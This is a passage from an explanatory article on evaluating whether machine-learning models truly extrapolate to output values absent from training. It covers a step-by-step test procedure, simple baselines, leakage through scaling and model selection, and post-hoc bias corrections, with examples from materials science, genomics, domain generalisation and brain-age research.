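Models like C occur in practice. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They left all compounds of one element out of training, then tested on those compounds. ALIGNN, a graph neural network, consistently overestimated the energies for compounds of hydrogen and of oxygen. Its R² was poor, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the correct values for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so it could still help to rank materials.

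A slope below 1 can also come from noise. If part of the target is unpredictable, the best prediction p is an average of the possible targets, and the target is y = p + e, where the noise e is uncorrelated with p. The slope of predictions against targets is then

variance of p / (variance of p + variance of e)

For the best possible model, the slope from regressing predictions on targets equals R², so a model with an R² of 0.8 has a slope of 0.8. If the predictions and errors both follow normal distributions, the slope stays the same when we keep only the highest targets. A slope of 0.8 on familiar values and 0.1 on tail values therefore needs an explanation other than noise.

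### A test procedure

The developer should set aside the sealed values in step 4 before training anything, even though they come into use last.

1. Compute all scaling constants from the training data, freeze them, and predict one example at a time. This rules out scores that depend on the range or average of the test set.
2. Convert the predictions to the original units and report the error for each absent value or narrow band of values. This rules out a good average that comes from familiar values.
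3. Compare the model with the best constant prediction, the nearest trained value and a linear model. This rules out results that a much simpler method could match.
4. During development, hold out other values in turn, and keep one gap or tail sealed until the design is final. This rules out a design that suits only the values used to choose it.
5. Change the rule in the validation data, rerun the evaluation without retraining, and require the score to fall. This rules out predictions that get their accuracy from the validation answers.
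6. Change the suspected shortcut and nothing else in the input. This rules out a model that depends on it.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds. This rules out a single lucky run.
8. Remove the ingredient that supposedly produced the improvement and keep everything else. This rules out a gain that really came from more tuning or a larger network.

An easy check for the first step is to predict the output for a reading of 15 on its own, then again in a batch with other readings. If the two predictions differ, the program is using information from the rest of the batch.

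### Errors for each value

One overall score can be misleading, as a case from 2020 shows. A developer's first classifier for data from electrodes in the brain had over 90% validation accuracy after training on only a handful of batches, although most of its outputs weren't valid numbers. The developer found that 92.4% of the examples were negative, so a classifier that always answered "negative" would be 92.4% accurate. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed such a classifier, because it would get 100% on negatives and 0% on positives. Rescaling the inputs got rid of the invalid outputs, but overall accuracy was a poor way to judge the repair.

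R² has a different problem, which is that it depends on how widely the test targets are spread. A mean squared error of 4 gives an R² of 0.88 on sensor targets spread evenly from 0 to 20, but −2 on targets spread evenly from 8 to 12. *Mind the gap* (de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in predictions of people's ages from brain scans. Groups with a narrower age range had lower R² but also smaller average errors, because everyone's age was closer to the group's mean. A model tested on a narrow gap can therefore have a low R² even when its errors are small, and those small errors may only reflect the narrow range of the targets.

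### Three simple baselines

The table gives the mean absolute errors of the three baselines for the four tail values and for three values in the gap between 8 and 12.

| Baseline | Tail values 25, 30, 35, 40 | Gap values 9, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant prediction, 10 | 22.5 | 0.67 |
| Nearest trained value | 12.5 | 1.33 |
| Linear model, y = 2x | 0 | 0 |

A baseline that always picks the trained value nearest the correct answer has the smallest error possible for a model that only repeats trained values. It isn't a usable model, because it needs the correct answer, but any model that beats it must predict at least some absent values. Such a model still may not follow the relation, since B beats the baseline in the tail and so does the training mean in this gap.

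*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared deep networks, including some pretrained on millions of cells, with simple baselines like these. The task was to predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when an experiment makes one or two genes more or less active.

No deep network consistently beat the training mean or a linear model on single-gene perturbations absent from the training data. For pairs of genes, every network had a larger error than adding the two genes' separate effects. Three of the networks gave nearly the same prediction for most genes whichever pair the experiment changed, much like the flat lines of A and B, and two others' predictions varied much less than the real measurements did.

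A weak baseline can make a network look good. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the linear model in one network's original evaluation appeared to predict no change for every unseen gene. The version of their own linear model that used perturbation data from another type of cell consistently beat all the others. *Systema*, which tested three networks on ten datasets, also found that the average of all perturbed cells did about as well as the networks. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the pretrained models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and it considers the question open.

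### Choosing models without the test values

If a developer tests 20 equally good models and chance moves each score by about 1 point (one standard deviation), the top-scoring model will look about 1.9 points better than it is. A test set used to choose among models therefore no longer gives a fair estimate of how good the chosen model is.

For the sensor, the developer could train each design three times, leaving out targets from 0 to 4, then 8 to 12, then 16 to 20, and choose the design that does best across the three omitted ranges. The developer would then retrain that design on the full range from 0 to 20 and test it once on the sealed targets from 20 to 40.

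*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how much the method of choosing an algorithm's settings matters in domain generalisation, where a network trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must work on a new one. For example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. For each test domain, they tried 20 settings of each algorithm and chose among them in three ways.

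The table compares accuracies from 2020, in per cent, for ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training domain. One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of coloured digits. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), colour and label have a strong relation in two of its domains and the opposite relation in the third.

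| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Validation data from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Choosing settings with test-domain data raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2%, which put IRM ahead of ordinary training on average across all seven datasets. Colored MNIST accounts for that entire lead, since ordinary training is still ahead by about 1.8 points across the other six. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, and still didn't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark. They recommend that every algorithm come with its own method for choosing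 settings. In 2020, no algorithm beat ordinary training's average by more than one point, whichever method they used to choose settings.

Holding out each training domain in turn gave the lowest averages, but this is only weak evidence against step 4, because much of the shortfall comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. For ordinary training, excluding it shrinks the shortfall relative to the usual validation data from 3.2 points to about 0.8. Colored MNIST has only three domains, and using one for testing and another for validation leaves just one for training. Holding out values works better when enough remain in the training data to show the relation.

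Later work supports the concern about model selection. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and suggests that a shortcut in the validation data caused the poor selection. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that noisy labels can reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. On a version of Colored MNIST with few wrong labels, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but with many wrong labels they did worse.

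Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested whether using several test domains reduces the unfair advantage of choosing settings on test data. On one set of three domains, choosing a separate model for each raised accuracy by 1.26 points, while choosing one model for all three raised it by 0.72. Across four such sets, the advantage fell by 35% to 79%. A setting that happens to suit one domain is less likely to suit all three, so a developer with enough data could hold back several gaps and tails for the final test instead of one.

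Yu and colleagues also found in 2023 that pretraining can supply information about the test domain. On a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet gave 67.9% accuracy, while training every layer gave 65.5%. Much of the test accuracy therefore came from the pretrained weights rather than from the training domains. When the pretraining used no labels, training every layer was better, at 57.3% compared with 43.4%. Their revised procedure also changed the ranking of algorithms.

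Later work still treats model selection as a problem. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before the 2020 study to inconsistent evaluation, and uses the same selection procedure for all nine methods it compares. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is stricter and argues that even one evaluation on a new domain uses that domain, and that any reusable benchmark for domain generalisation is therefore contradictory. These benchmarks test familiar classes in new kinds of image, so their accuracies don't measure whether a network can predict output values absent from its training data. Tests of absent values have the same problem when models are chosen on test data.

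### Changing the rule, the shortcut and the ingredient

The fifth step needs two changed rules because each reveals a different fault. First, the developer can replace the validation targets with targets from another rising line and rerun the whole evaluation, including any scaling. The score should fall sharply, but it stays perfect if each set has its own scaling constants, as it did for y = 7x + 100.

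The second change keeps the same readings but reverses the order of their targets. C's R² then falls from −0.15 to −4.15, while A and B keep exactly the same scores because their predictions are constant and the order of the targets doesn't affect them. Reversal alone would not detect separate scaling, because the score under separate scaling also falls when the relation changes direction.

For the sensor with the lamp, the developer can test for the shortcut by switching the lamp on and off at a familiar reading and checking that the prediction stays the same. At a reading of 3, the correct output is 6 whether the lamp is on or off, but the first lamp rule gives 6 with it off and 18 with it on. A model that always predicts 10 passes this test, so the developer should also change the reading while leaving the lamp alone, and check that the prediction changes by the right amount.

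In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) found models that fail this second check despite good scores. They predicted ships' yearly fuel use with linear models and decision trees, not neural networks, and compared these models with an engineering formula. According to the formula, the engine power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing down by 10% cuts the power by about 27% but makes the voyage take 11% longer, so the main engine should burn about 19% less fuel if its efficiency stays the same.

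All the fitted models predicted total fuel use in a later year to within a few per cent. But when Kasahara and colleagues changed only the ships' speeds, the models without built-in physics predicted almost no change in fuel use. Models that matched the formula's response to speed implied that slowing dry bulk ships would pay for itself, while those that predicted almost no change implied that it wouldn't.

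The changed shortcut also has to differ enough from the one in the training data. In 2022 experiments on Colored MNIST, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* reports high accuracy in the two domains where colour predicts the label the same way, and poor accuracy in the domain where the relation is reversed. Adding a domain with the opposite relation brought the worst accuracy close to the median, but adding another with the usual relation didn't. A test on several new domains can therefore miss a shortcut if they all preserve it.

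For the seventh step, the developer should report each network separately, because averaging wrong predictions from both sides of a gap can give the right answer. Starting weights are also only one source of random variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

Their results also show why the last step matters. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they got 85.7% accuracy in 2020 with ordinary training, while the best earlier result they list, from a specialised algorithm, is 84.5%. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, so a new algorithm tested with all three could be credited with gains that they produced.

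A developer could test per-example rescaling by replacing each input's measured size with one constant while keeping the network, data and tuning budget the same. If the tail predictions are still as good, the measured size wasn't responsible for their accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) applies the same principle to training data by changing the mixture of image styles and testing every model on the same images. It finds that models trained on a diverse mixture do better on a style absent from training than models trained on mostly natural images.

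### Corrections fitted after training

C's predictions are all 6 too low, so a developer with one example whose label is 25 could fix them by adding 6 to each. The same procedure adds 5 to A's predictions and subtracts 7.5 from B's, after which both models predict 25 for every input.

All three models now predict 25 correctly, but 25 is no longer an absent value, because its label was used to choose the offsets. The other three absent values give a fair test. The corrected C is right on all of them, while the other two models are off by 5, 10 and 15. An offset is therefore evidence of wider generalisation only if it improves predictions for values that weren't used to choose it. The bias that Hinton and colleagues fitted for the omitted digit 3 wasn't tested this way. If a model's error grows with the output, the correction needs a slope as well as an offset, so the developer needs two absent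 values to fit it and at least a third to test it.

Research on brain scans shows how such a correction can go wrong. Models that estimate age from scans tend to guess too high for young people and too low for old ones. A common correction fits a line, α × age + β, to the predicted ages and then calculates

corrected prediction = prediction + true age − (α × true age + β)

The formula includes the true age that the model is supposed to predict. For a model that always predicts 32.5, α is 0 and β is 32.5, so the corrected prediction equals the true age. Researchers can legitimately use the correction to remove the effect of age when they compare groups of patients, but the accuracy of the corrected predictions is meaningless.

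In 2022, de Lange and colleagues shuffled up to 75% of the ages to weaken the relation between scans and ages, and found that the corrected scores generally indicated high accuracy even for models that had performed poorly before correction. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* cites a proof that the correlation between corrected and true ages stays above about 0.87 even if the scans contain no information about age. A 2025 review, *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, still warns that some corrections inflate R².

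A correction can avoid this by using only the prediction. *White matter brain age as a biomarker of cerebrovascular burden* fits α and β on separate validation data, then calculates (prediction − β)/α for each test person. It states the assumption that the same constants apply. This works for C, with α = 1 and β = −6, but not for A or B, because their α is zero and the formula would divide by it. If α is 0.2, the correction multiplies random errors by five, so a model with a shallow slope may rank examples correctly and still predict their values badly. Removing a bias can also make predictions less accurate. In *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis*, a correction changed the correlation between age and error from −0.241 to −0.033 but raised the mean absolute error from 2.81 to 2.89 years.

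### Checking that a test set is really outside

For outputs, the developer can count the test targets that lie outside the training range or in an empty bin. For inputs, the developer needs a measure of distance from the training data and should apply it before looking at the errors. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, instead counts a case as interpolation if the model turns out to be accurate, so under its definition no model could extrapolate accurately.

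Generalisation to unfamiliar inputs and generalisation to unfamiliar output values also need separate tests. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* uses one test set of unfamiliar structures with familiar property values, and another of familiar structures with property values outside the training range.

In 2024, Li and colleagues examined over 700 supposed extrapolation tests in materials science, each of which left out something such as a chemical element or a type of crystal structure. ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left out one element from a large database, and boosted trees did so on 68%. To find out why, the researchers made a two-dimensional map of the numbers each model used to represent materials and estimated how densely the training data covered each test point.

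Most of the easy tests were interpolation. One earlier study had presented accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large networks, but 92% of those materials lay in regions of the map that the training data covered well. When the researchers left oxygen out of the training data, 87% of the test materials lay outside those regions. R² was near 0 for these materials and above 0.9 for the rest. More data didn't always help with the hard tests. In 2024, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times larger.

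The map has weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that coverage predicted errors only on average. A network's features can also fail to separate inputs that differ in an important way. If a sensor network's features stop changing above a reading of 10, readings of 10 and 20 land on the same point, so the check classes 20 as familiar if 10 is. These tests also examined unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show whether the models could predict output values absent from the training data.

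Kasahara and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. If μ is the list of training means and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the squared distance of an input x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

They reported the share of test points beyond the 95th percentile of the training distances, which would be about 5% if the test data resembled the training data. They also reported an excess, which measures how far beyond that threshold the points lie. It is the average amount by which log D² exceeds the threshold, counting points within the threshold as zero, divided by the standard deviation of log D² in the training data. For sensor readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, the threshold is 4.75 from the mean, so a reading of 15 has an excess of 0.74 and a reading of 20 has an excess of 1.15.

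The same split can be a hard test for one model and an easy one for another, depending on the features each model uses. When Kasahara and colleagues held out the largest quarter of dry bulk ships, 45% were beyond the threshold for the models without built-in physics, but only 2% were for the physics-based regressions. When they held out the ships that had travelled farthest, the figures were 13% and about 90%.

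The distance predicted the tree-based models' errors poorly, and Kasahara and colleagues warn that a small distance doesn't prove a point is inside the training data. For example, a reading of 5 falls in the sensor's gap but has a distance of zero because it equals the training mean. A density estimate would detect the gap if it used a small enough neighbourhood.

Pretraining data needs the same check. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined a 200-million-image version of the training data for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. They found that at least 7.9% of it consisted of drawings, paintings or similar pictures. Many researchers had taken CLIP's good results on such pictures as evidence that it generalises to new styles. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural images, it did noticeably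 worse on the other styles. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or similar. Removing near-copies is therefore not enough to make a style absent from training, and the same is probably true of an output value.

### Interpreting the results

The table assumes frozen scaling constants and errors in the original units.

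| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1 and small errors on the sealed values, for nearly every seed, and a much lower score under both changed rules | The model predicts those absent values. Values farther out remain untested. |
| Slope near 1, with an offset that also corrects other absent values | The model follows the relation but has the wrong level. |
| Slope near 0, with predictions near the edge of the training range | The model falls back on familiar values. |
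| Slope near 0, but a smaller error than the nearest trained value | The model outputs a constant that suits this test set, possibly because of leakage. |
| Better validation score, but no smaller errors on absent values | The change improved only the fit to familiar values. |
| Score still high after a switch to a different rising line | The validation answers are reaching the predictions through scaling or a correction. |
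| Improvement remains after removing the claimed ingredient | Something else caused the improvement. |
| Small errors in a gap around the training mean | Ambiguous: the model may have joined the two sides or fallen back to the mean. A gap elsewhere would help to decide. |
| Slope of 0.5 on both familiar and absent values | Ambiguous: the targets may be noisy, or the model may be weak everywhere. |
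| Success with some seeds and failure with others | Ambiguous: the network can represent a suitable rule, but the training data may not determine it. |
| Good predictions for inputs close to the training data | Ambiguous: the inputs may be familiar, or the distance may miss the relevant difference. |
| Validation score rises while accuracy on absent values falls | Ambiguous: a shortcut, noisy labels or chance could cause this. |
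| Every model fails, including the linear one | Ambiguous: the relation may change outside the training range, or the inputs may lack the necessary information. |
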